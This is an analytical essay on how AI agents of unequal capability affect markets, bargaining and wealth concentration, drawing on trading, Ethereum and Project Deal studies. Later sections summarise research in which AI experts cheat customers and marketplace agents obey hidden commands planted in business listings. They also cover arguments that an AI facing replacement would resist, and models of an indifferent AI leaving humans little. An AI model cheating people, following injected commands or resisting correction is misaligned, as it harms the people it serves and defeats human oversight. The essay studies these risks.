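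Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain how the result fails when the conditions don't hold. A patient trader can outlast a better-informed one. Suppose people in the betting model also spend some of their wealth each round, and Maria reinvests 98% of hers while the agent reinvests 95%. Her advantage from saving is ln 0.98 − ln 0.95, or about 0.031 per round, which is more than the 0.020 she loses through her mistaken belief. She ends up with nearly all the money, and the price settles at the wrong value, €0.50.

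When markets are incomplete, a person with mistaken beliefs can end up with most of the wealth. In one example, two people save by buying an asset that doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, while the other expects it to triple and therefore saves more. Ten periods after the two are equally wealthy, the person with correct beliefs has less than 2% of their combined wealth. If the two could bet on the asset's return, the optimist would lose, but the market offers no such bet.

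In an economy that keeps growing or shrinking, people's preferences about when to consume can also determine who survives. The models also let people trade away all of their future income, which hardly anyone with a salary can do, so Maria might lose her savings to the agent but would still have next month's wages.

The theory is least developed for the case that may matter most with capable AI agents, where one side has better information and others can try to infer it from prices. If the price reveals everything the agent knows, its knowledge gives it no advantage. If the price reveals only part of it, better-informed traders drive out the others in some models but not all. Blume and Easley wrote in 2008 that economists could say little about this case in general.

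### Races that last millionths of a second

Financial exchanges are a good test of how much a tiny advantage can be worth. Most use a neutral rule that processes orders one at a time, starting with the best price and, among equal prices, the earliest order.

Suppose a dealer offers a share at €10.00 when a price change on another exchange makes it worth €10.02. The dealer tries to cancel the offer, and several trading firms try to buy the share before it is cancelled. All of them have seen the same public price and know what to do, so the fastest wins. Buying at the outdated price is called latency arbitrage.

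Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) instead uses the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races in the average FTSE 100 stock | 537 a day |
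| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the top three firms | 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |

The top three firms dominated because they took part far more often than others did. They also accounted for 66% of the losses, so they didn't win an unusually large proportion of their attempts. This resembles the lottery, where participants with high costs buy few tickets or none. But the lottery gives the second-largest investor a chance in proportion to their tickets, while a firm that finishes a race a millionth of a second late gets nothing. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, when rewards rise steeply enough with investment, each participant wants either to spend slightly more than the strongest rival or not to compete.

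Other traders pay for these races. The top six firms made about 80% of the trades against outdated offers, by value, but had posted only 42% of those offers, so on balance they took money from everyone else. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about half a basis point, or 50 cents for every €10,000 traded. Dealers charge more because they expect to lose some races, and without the races the cost of trading would fall by an estimated 17%. Across the world's stock markets, the races might cost $5 billion a year, but that figure is much less certain than the London ones because it is extrapolated from a single exchange.

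Yet most investors are probably better off than they were before trading became electronic. Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic trading has clearly reduced overall trading costs, mostly in its early years. Investors can therefore pay less than before even while a few firms take most of the gains from speed. They could pay less still if exchanges stopped rewarding such small differences in speed.

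### Making tiny speed advantages worthless

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed such a reform in 2015. They argued that the races come from how exchanges treat time. Even if all firms saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, the exchange would process one order before the others, and that firm would profit. Each firm therefore has reason to spend money to become slightly faster, and its rivals have to match it, although investors gain almost nothing from learning a price a millionth of a second sooner.

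Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price. The dealer usually has time to cancel the €10.00 offer before the batch closes. If not, all the firms that want the share have to compete on price in the same auction, and they bid it up to about €10.02, so the dealer loses little or nothing.

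A small lead in speed then matters only for news that arrives just before a batch closes. Suppose one firm reacts 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals. If a batch closes every tenth of a second, the firm can use its lead only when news arrives in a particular ten-thousandth of that interval. Being faster would rarely be worth the price of a new microwave link.

The batch auction treats all orders alike, as the old rule did. It removes the reward for tiny differences in speed without handicapping fast firms. Larger differences in ability still matter. If one agent needs a twentieth of a second to understand a company's accounts and its rivals need ten seconds, it will trade in many batches before they respond. An exchange could reduce this advantage by making its batches longer, but everyone would then wait longer to trade.

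### Who builds Ethereum's blocks

Speed races mostly start afresh each time, but in other markets winning one round makes it easier to win the next. Ethereum gave up proof of work in September 2022 and now chooses the participants who add blocks, called validators, by how much currency they have deposited. Specialised builders usually assemble the blocks, and the validator takes the one that comes with the highest payment.

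The order of transactions within a block can be worth a lot of money. For example, a trader who spots a price difference between two exchanges may pay a builder to put their trade first. Builders that attract the most valuable transactions can therefore afford the highest bids.

No builder had more than 20% of this market in late 2022, but three builders together had about 90% from October 2024 to August 2025, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025), which covers January 2024 to April 2025, reports that the market was 2.5 times as concentrated, by one standard index, as mining had been just before Ethereum abandoned it.

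The market has stayed concentrated even though two of those three leaders have since lost their places. Rsync-builder closed in December 2025, and Beaverbuild gave up its own builder to join BuilderNet, a network whose members share transactions. *No Place to Hide* (2026) reports that the third, Titan, built 47.7% of blocks between November 2025 and April 2026. In an undated snapshot of about one day's blocks in Rated's *PBS Landscape*, Titan had 51%, BuilderNet 30% and a newer builder, Quasar, 16%.

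Zhang and colleagues describe a feedback loop behind this. Traders want their transactions to go through quickly, so they prefer a builder that wins often. Some send their transactions to only one builder, which helps that builder win more often and attract more traders. The researchers identify 75 of these exclusive streams, which supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. Clever software didn't protect a builder's lead for long, because rivals could study its published blocks and copy the method, but they couldn't copy its relationships with traders.

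This loop seems to have mattered most while the leaders were rising. From October 2024, Titan's and Beaverbuild's market shares no longer closely followed their income from exclusive transactions, and smaller builders with valuable exclusive deals didn't grow much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the market's design leads to concentration. Their evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is mainly correlations within a single market.

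Profits appear to be even more concentrated than blocks. In August 2026, *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) found that Titan built about half of all blocks but received 80–85% of the builders' surplus, the value that builders keep after paying validators. Rosenmayr and Samadi used public data, but their firm, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company. The surplus overstates profit because builders later refund some of it to the traders who sent them transactions.

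The auction helps explain this gap. If Titan's transactions make its block worth 1.2 ETH and the best rival block is worth 1 ETH, Titan can win by paying slightly more than 1 ETH and keep nearly 0.2 ETH. A builder with the same transactions as its rivals has to bid almost the full value of its block. In the lottery, too, the participant with half-price tickets won 53% of the prize on average but made 92% of all the profit.

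Validators have still received most of the value. Since the start of 2024 they have earned $1.36 billion from these auctions, while builders have kept a surplus of $404 million. But the builders' surplus has grown from an average of 29% of the validators' earnings to more than 35% in many weeks of 2026. New builders can still enter the market if they are willing to lose money at first. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that Quasar and BuilderNet won blocks by paying more than the blocks were worth, as Titan had done earlier.

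### Who profits in prediction markets

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, are the closest real counterpart to Maria's bets with the agent. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses about 1.14 billion transactions on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, and finds that the top 1% of its 3.1 million wallets account for 79% of financial participation.

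This doesn't mean that the top 1% make most of the profits. A wallet may be large because its owner started out rich, and large traders can suffer large losses. According to the study, people who risk money don't necessarily have better information. One person may also use many wallets, which would make trading look less concentrated than it is.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates what accurate forecasts could have earned by calculating the returns of imaginary traders who each bet according to one forecaster's predictions. None of the statistical models tested would have made money in the presidential contests on Kalshi, an American exchange, which had drawn more than $200 million. A trader who believed the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight would have earned 58 cents per dollar on races for individual House seats, where the contracts were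 only six days old and few people traded them.

Small markets might therefore leave room for better forecasters because too little money is at stake to attract many competitors. An AI agent that could follow thousands of them cheaply might find more opportunities than a person. But prices also differed between some large markets. Someone who believed Polymarket's prices would have earned 73 cents per dollar by betting against Kalshi's on the national presidential race. That return depends on the result of a single election, so it could easily be luck.

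Neither study tracks what individual traders won and lost over time. The betting model predicts that money gradually moves to the best forecasters. A proper test would have to show that the same traders keep winning because of their forecasts.

### Is concentration through fair steps objectionable?

If everyone follows neutral rules and agrees to each trade, it isn't obvious that anyone can complain about the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts with whatever distribution of wealth you consider just, perhaps an equal one. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people come to watch him over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else.

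Nozick argues that if the first distribution was just and each step was voluntary, the resulting distribution must be just too. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it on basketball, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. A government that wanted to keep everyone equal would have to forbid such exchanges or keep taking the proceeds away.

John Rawls argued in "The Basic Structure as Subject" (1977) that many separate agreements, each fair, can together destroy the conditions that made them fair, such as a reasonably equal opportunity to compete. He called these conditions background justice. Individuals can't be expected to protect it, because they can't foresee how millions of transactions will combine. Rawls therefore wanted people to make their own deals freely under fairly simple rules, while institutions such as inheritance taxes periodically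 corrected the overall result.

The Ethereum builders illustrate his concern. A trader does nothing wrong by sending transactions to Titan, nor does Titan by accepting them. But if thousands of such choices mean that a newcomer has to lose money for months before it can compete, the later auctions are less open than the first ones, although their rules haven't changed. Chamberlain's earnings don't by themselves make it harder for another player to score. But G. A. Cohen, a critic of Nozick, pointed out that the earnings may still give Chamberlain power over other people, including some who never bought a ticket, and that the fans may not have thought about this when they paid.

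Unlike Chamberlain's fans, who got the evening they paid for, Maria agrees to each bet because she has misjudged the odds. Nozick's theory forbids force and fraud, and the agent uses neither, so he would presumably let it keep the money. But if consent matters because people are usually good judges of their own interests, his conclusion is less convincing, since the agent profits from Maria judging hers badly.

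Better prices count in favour of concentration on both Rawls's and Nozick's views. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst-off, as long as opportunities remain fair. Nozick held that someone's property mustn't leave others worse off than they would otherwise have been, but whether it does depends on the alternative we compare it with. Investors in London paid less than when the dealers were human, but an estimated 17% of their remaining cost came from races that another neutral rule could have prevented.

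Nozick's argument also doesn't determine which neutral rule an exchange should adopt. If an exchange switches to batch auctions, fast firms keep what they have already earned and whatever they earn under the new rule. A follower of Nozick could say that the exchange's owners may choose either rule, and that traders who dislike the choice can go elsewhere. Traders can do that only while another exchange is worth using, and concentration may leave them without one.

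## What happens when AI agents of unequal strength bargain for people?

Maria's bets with the AI agent were hypothetical, but researchers have begun to measure what happens when AI agents of unequal strength trade on people's behalf. The experiment closest to real life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents haggled over their users' belongings.

### An office market run by agents

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its Claude model interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to instruct one agent per person. The agents listed items, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the people they represented.

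Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned only at the end which copy was real. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods.

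Chance decided who got which model in the mixed markets, so Anthropic could estimate how much the model mattered:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
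| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

Items sold for $20.05 on average, so having an Opus agent earned a seller about 13% of that price and saved a buyer about 12%. If we add the two effects, an item would fetch about $5 more when an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than when a Haiku agent sold it to an Opus agent.

The price effects may be overestimates because only the models were assigned at random, not the deals, and Opus agents might have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers. It's also unclear whether Opus agents created additional deals or took them from Haiku users. The real market, which used only Opus, had slightly fewer deals than the average of about 196 across the four markets.

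The participants were volunteers who worked together at Anthropic, and all the agents came from the company too. Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive, and one participant wanted his coworkers to see him as "nice and not a haggler". A business dealing with strangers would have less reason to hold back, so the gap could be larger in ordinary commerce.

### Why haggling rewards a better agent

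When two people haggle through agents, they can settle on any price both accept, so the agents' skill can determine the price, whereas in a second-price auction the bids determine it.

In the experiment, one seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. The surplus is then $50, and the two agents split it very differently:

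| Seller's agent | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | $38 | $8 | $42 |
| Opus | $65 | $35 | $15 |

The price is about 70% higher with Opus, but the seller's gain is more than four times as large. A few dollars can therefore be a large share of someone's gain from a deal. Both people are still better off than without a sale, since either could have refused.

A stronger agent can move the price in several ways. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. An agent can also work out the other side's limit and make an offer just inside it, as Alice did when she knew Bob's tastes in cake. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of letting agents negotiate.

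A strategy-proof rule removes most of these opportunities, as deferred acceptance does in school choice. For the bike, the market could set a price of $55 that each side can only accept or refuse. The agents would then have nothing to haggle over, but the sale would fall through if the buyer's limit were $50, even though the seller would have accepted $31.

### Losses that people don't notice

Anthropic's participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06, so both looked fair.

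Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if nobody could tell the difference. With such a small group, at least 20 people would have had to prefer the same model's result for the split to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference.

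Ordinary users would have less evidence, because they would see only one price for each item. If prices for similar purchases typically vary by $10 for reasons unrelated to the agent, someone comparing two agents would need roughly 130 purchases with each before a difference of $2.45 clearly stood out. Participants in the real market averaged about five deals each. A company that runs thousands of agents could easily find the same difference.

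Customers usually switch away from a poor product, but they have no reason to switch if they can't see the loss. People with weaker agents might keep them for years, even if a better one would quickly pay for itself. The courts may not help much either because, as Sharp and colleagues point out, existing law isn't well suited to harm that builds up from many small disadvantages without any single clear wrong.

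### When weak agents break their limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that stronger agents got better deals. They had nine models haggle in simulated sales of 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget.

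The researchers then compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing they were comparing had reached a deal, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model:

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from the retail price | Amount paid, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
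| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |

Across three weak models, sellers received 9.5% less on average and buyers paid about 2% more. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit can be much larger. A dealer who normally keeps 20% of the price as profit would lose almost half of that profit if the price fell by 9.5%.

In Project Deal, by contrast, buyers and sellers gained about equally from a better model. One likely reason for the difference is that even a strong buyer got only a 6% discount from Zhu's strong seller. A weak buyer therefore had little to lose unless it paid more than the retail price, while a weak seller's price could fall to the wholesale cost.

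Some weak agents did even worse. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, accepted prices above its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and below its user's cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Other buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early, although their instructions discouraged it. The seller raised its price in response, and they agreed to pay more than the retail price.

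The right to refuse a bad deal protects people only if their agents use it. A user could restore this protection with a spending limit that the payment system enforces, but an agent could still bargain badly below the limit. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with large budgets settled sooner and got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller.

Newer models have overtaken all nine, and GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to current products. The general pattern may last longer. When the researchers tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, the larger versions got better deals in both roles, and Project Deal found a gap between two models that one company offered at the same time. Model size hardly affected prices in Keppo and colleagues' research on collusion, but their agents were all sellers that benefited from high prices, whereas agents that haggle with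 each other have opposing interests.

### How much depends on the user

Anthropic's participants didn't measurably benefit from telling their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less than other buyers.

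In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that negotiated as buyers and sellers, and compared the results with haggling between humans in the same setting. Results varied at least as much when similar agents negotiated as when people did. Who had written an agent's instructions affected the results as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more. The researchers call the skill of directing an agent "machine fluency" and describe it as a possible new source of inequality (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions*, 2025).

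The two experiments' results may differ because Anthropic's participants didn't write their own instructions. Claude interviewed them instead, which may have hidden differences in how well people can direct an agent. If so, a good interview could protect people who would write poor instructions.

Neither experiment let people step in once bargaining began. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that research like that of Imas and his co-authors does not address how much control users keep. Someone who uses an agent only for advice could still reject a bad price, but would have to follow the negotiation.

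People can also negotiate directly with an AI system. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulated hiring negotiations with a study of real users. In the simulations, the human side's personality mattered most, and agreeable negotiators scored fewer points. With real users, personality had little effect, and the AI system's visible characteristics mattered much more. Its transparency had strong effects, but they weren't consistently good or bad. Simulations may therefore poorly predict which people will lose to an AI negotiator.

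### Speed and dishonest sellers

An agent also has to find sellers and compare their offers before it can haggle. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's needs. Some models came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. Those models did worse when they had to search, and worse still when the search returned more results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and only 4% with the older GPT-4o.

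All the models favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. A restaurant could therefore gain more from answering faster than from serving better or cheaper food, just as trading firms gain from being a few millionths of a second ahead. Many of the stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of a search list, so a market might reduce the problem by delivering offers in batches, the way a frequent batch auction handles orders.

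More capable models resisted deception better. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used hidden commands. But Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some tests, so an agent that is hard to deceive can still choose badly. The researchers tested the models separately, not against each other.

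Some sellers know more than any customer's agent can find out. A car owner, for example, may be unable to tell whether a mechanic made the right repair. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with four experts and four customers, all using GPT-5.1. In each of 16 rounds, every customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment fixed only small problems, and an expert could provide it while charging for the expensive one. Erlei and Meub compared the results with an earlier experiment on people:

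| Result | Human experts and customers | AI experts told to be selfish | AI experts told to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big problems given the cheap treatment | 73% | 100% | 2% |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 3.95 | 4.37 |
| Customers per active expert | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Customer's average profit per round | 1.21 | 2.50 | 5.55 |
| Expert's average profit per round | 2.36 | 1.31 | −0.01 |

Selfish AI experts cheated more than human experts did, but their customers still earned more than the human experts' customers, because competition pushed prices down. The customers' agents seem to have looked mainly at prices and given little weight to the experts' incentives. When they could recognise selfish experts from earlier rounds, they kept going back to ones that had cheated them and earned only 0.87 per round, compared with the 1.60 they could have earned by staying out of the market.

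A change in the rules also affected these agents differently from people. When experts could charge only for the treatment they had provided, human participants achieved 34% of the possible gains from trade, up from 13%. Among AI agents whose experts had no stated goal, the share fell from 47% to 9%. A rule that works well among people may therefore need retesting before agents use it.

Erlei and Meub nearly eliminated cheating by instructing experts to pursue only fairness, but this may not work everywhere. In other settings, Huang and colleagues found that agents warned to behave fairly could keep exploiting others if they still gained from it. A business also has little reason to give its agent Erlei and Meub's instruction when honest experts earn nothing.

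### Could cheap agents narrow existing gaps?

Sharp and colleagues separate three kinds of inequality between users of AI agents:

- **Availability** is whether someone can get an agent and use it effectively, which also depends on cost, language and skills.
- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and temperament.
- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run.

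Everyone in Project Deal had one agent, and only the agents' quality varied. It doesn't show how someone without an agent would have fared, and a first agent might be worth more to that person than an upgrade is to someone who already has one. It also doesn't show what happens when one user has many agents. A buyer with 50 simple agents could get quotes from 50 sellers and might do better than a buyer with one excellent negotiator. Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that several limited agents can outperform a more advanced one, especially when the limited agents differ from one another.

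The falling price of running AI models is an important part of the case that agents could reduce inequality. If the improvements from better models keep shrinking, a cheap agent may be good enough for most tasks. It could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who struggle with bureaucracy, or compare prices and spot deceptive ones. Small firms could take on work that used to require a large staff. Agents may also be easier to use, and Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT spread quickly in poorer countries partly because people could instruct it in ordinary language.

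Some studies have found that AI tools help less experienced workers most. But those workers used AI as an assistant, and Sharp and colleagues doubt the result will carry over to agents that manage whole processes with little human input. Companies also have reason to charge a premium for their best agents, or for large numbers of them.

The case for cheap agents seems strongest when helping one person doesn't hurt another. An agent that helps a pensioner claim a benefit is just as useful to her if her neighbour has a better agent. When she buys a car, though, her result depends on how her agent compares with the dealer's. If both agents improve equally, she may pay the same price as before, and if the dealer's improves faster, she may pay more. People with few alternatives are also likely to rely on their agents most, so poor performance or an outage would hurt them more than it would hurt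 people who can hire a lawyer or an accountant.

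## Why would a far stronger party keep to neutral rules?

Every guarantee so far assumes that somebody enforces the rules. Maria's honest bid protects her only if the auctioneer gives the painting to the winner, and her right to refuse a trade does little for her if the other side can take her things anyway. A party strong enough to overpower the enforcers can choose whether to follow the rules. Political philosophers have long asked why such a party would follow them, and bargaining theory gives a quantitative answer.

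### Rules among rough equals

Thomas Hobbes argued in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that people are nearly equal in ability. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Since nobody can rely on strength alone, people have reason to accept common rules and a ruler who enforces them. Later in the book, Hobbes writes that if one man's power had been irresistible, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else as he saw fit.

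In section 3 of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined the same inequality with humans as the stronger party, living among rational creatures too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will. Society, he wrote, "supposes a degree of equality". He added that their superiority over American Indians had tempted Europeans to see themselves in this position and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

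The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart counted "approximate equality" among the plain facts that explain why all societies have rules against violence. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he notes that nobody is strong enough to dominate others for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. People who were immensely stronger and needed less rest might gain little from mutual restraint. AI systems could come closer to that description than any person. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that even a system less clever than a person could copy itself instantly and work around the clock.

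In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls included rough equality among the "circumstances of justice", the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. Under these conditions, resources are moderately scarce, people's aims conflict, and their abilities are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest.

### Explaining restraint and justifying it

These arguments can explain why people keep rules without showing that people are right to break them when they can. Hart is mostly offering an explanation. Rawls uses rough equality to describe when questions of justice arise, but to answer them he asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own strengths. He denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" could be a conception of justice.

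Rawls took his example from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who in 1955 used bargaining theory to divide evenings between two neighbours, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter. Both dislike the noise when they play at once, but Matthew prefers it to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Failure to agree therefore hurts Luke more, and Braithwaite's calculation gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls objected that nobody had shown the calculation's starting situation to be morally acceptable.

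Hume's conclusion that the weak creatures would have no rights is harder to accept. Newborn babies and people with certain severe disabilities can't threaten anyone, but stealing from them is still unjust. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories based on a contract between rough equals fail animals and people with disabilities for this reason. Hume's own example also supports the objection, because the colonists' power explains how they could take land without being punished but doesn't give them a right to it.

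If duties to the weak don't depend on how powerful the weak are, a far stronger party ought to respect neutral rules. But this gives it a reason to respect them only if it cares about doing what it ought. To predict what a party that doesn't care would do, we need to know what it stands to gain or lose.

### What a bargain guarantees

Suppose Maria and a large company farm beside the same river. Each earns €30,000 a year alone, and they could earn €100,000 together by sharing a canal. John Nash proposed in 1950 that they would choose the division that maximizes

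(Maria's income − her income without a deal) × (the company's income − its income without a deal).

The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. If that is €30,000 each and a deal would create a surplus of €40,000, they split the surplus equally. Nash's formula is neutral, since swapping the two parties' positions would swap their incomes.

But the disagreement point depends on what the parties can do to each other, as Nash emphasized in 1953. Suppose the company could divert the river without losing anything itself and leave Maria with nothing. It may also be more patient, or better at committing to a position. Economists represent such advantages by giving the stronger side's gain more weight in the formula.

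| Maria's income if talks fail | Company's income if talks fail | Company's share of the surplus | Maria's income from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | €30,000 | 50% | €50,000 |
| €0 | €30,000 | 50% | €35,000 |
| €30,000 | €30,000 | 90% | €34,000 |
| €0 | €30,000 | 90% | €7,000 |

In the last case, Maria accepts €7,000 because she would otherwise get nothing. Nobody uses force, the canal gets built, and both sides prefer the deal to no deal. Yet she would have been €23,000 better off if the company had never come to the river. When AI agents haggled over office workers' belongings, anyone who refused a deal kept what they had. Maria lacks that protection because the company controls what happens to her if she refuses.

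### How much an indifferent AI would leave

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this reasoning to humanity and AI. The question is whether both will stay better off together than apart, a relationship that biologists call mutualism. The argument has four premises:

1. Mutualism lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.
2. People are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or it is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning that it cares enough about their welfare.
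3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose their leverage.
4. AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned versions reliably face sanctions.

The first premise is a definition, and the third is an assumption. Mohseni derives the other two from a model. If all four are true, mutualism between people and highly capable AI depends on alignment, and alignment depends on sanctions.

The model has one unit of resources, representing things like land, energy and materials. People get a share *x*, and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are for people. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1. To be as well off as before, they now need *sx* to equal 1, so their share must be 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they need a tenth of the resources.

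An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only if refusing would cost it more. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human cooperation, and let γ be the cost people could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. With a deal, its output is proportional to 1 − *x*. Without one, its output is proportional to θ − γ. It therefore never leaves people a share above 1 − θ + γ, and they can be better off than before AI only if

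1/*s* < (1 − θ) + γ.

The two terms on the right are the two kinds of leverage, the AI's dependence on people and their ability to hurt it. If *s* is 10, people need more than 10% to come out ahead:

| Productivity the AI keeps without people (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Upper limit on people's share | Can people be better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | No |
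| 95% | 7% | 12% | Yes |
| 100% | 7% | 7% | No |
| 100% | 12% | 12% | Yes |

Once the AI no longer depends on people, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. This becomes harder as the AI grows. If people could destroy 20 units, that would be 20% of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 2% for one that can produce 1,000. Growth can also help, because being able to destroy 2% is enough if resources have become 100 times as productive in human hands. The outcome depends on whether people's needs shrink faster than their relative ability to do damage.

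Meeting the condition makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the AI is fully independent, people can impose a loss of 20%, and they would lose half of their earlier welfare if bargaining failed. With equal bargaining power, they get 10.5% of the resources in the model, slightly more than they need. If the AI's gain has nine times the weight of theirs, they get 5.3%, and their welfare falls to about 65% of its level before AI.

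An AI that cares about people may leave them enough even when they have no leverage. But if its own goal can always use more resources, each unit it leaves to people sets that goal back further as the AI becomes more capable, so it has to care about them more. In the model with *s* at 10, an AI that no longer needs people must put a weight of at least 61% on their welfare when its capability is 10, and at least 94% when its capability is 100. The exact percentages depend on the units the model uses for welfare and output. If *s* grew as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight would stop rising.

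How worrying this is depends largely on the third premise. Mohseni gives reasons for it, including that robots might take over the whole supply chain for computing, but accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The basic model also treats humanity as one party. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, the AI can make them compete, and each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as advanced chips, could do well long after everyone else had lost their bargaining power.

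### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, mainly to protect humans. Under current law an AI system is a company's property, and the company would want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The system facing replacement would have reason to resist. Each side would then do best by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace.

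Salib and Goldstein rely on many small deals to keep the peace, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and they would lose all later deals if they went to war. A single contract that promised peace wouldn't work, because if either side broke it, there might be nobody left to sue. In their illustrative numbers, the two sides can have at most 6,000 between them without contracts and 10,000 with repeated trade. An AI system that owned property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

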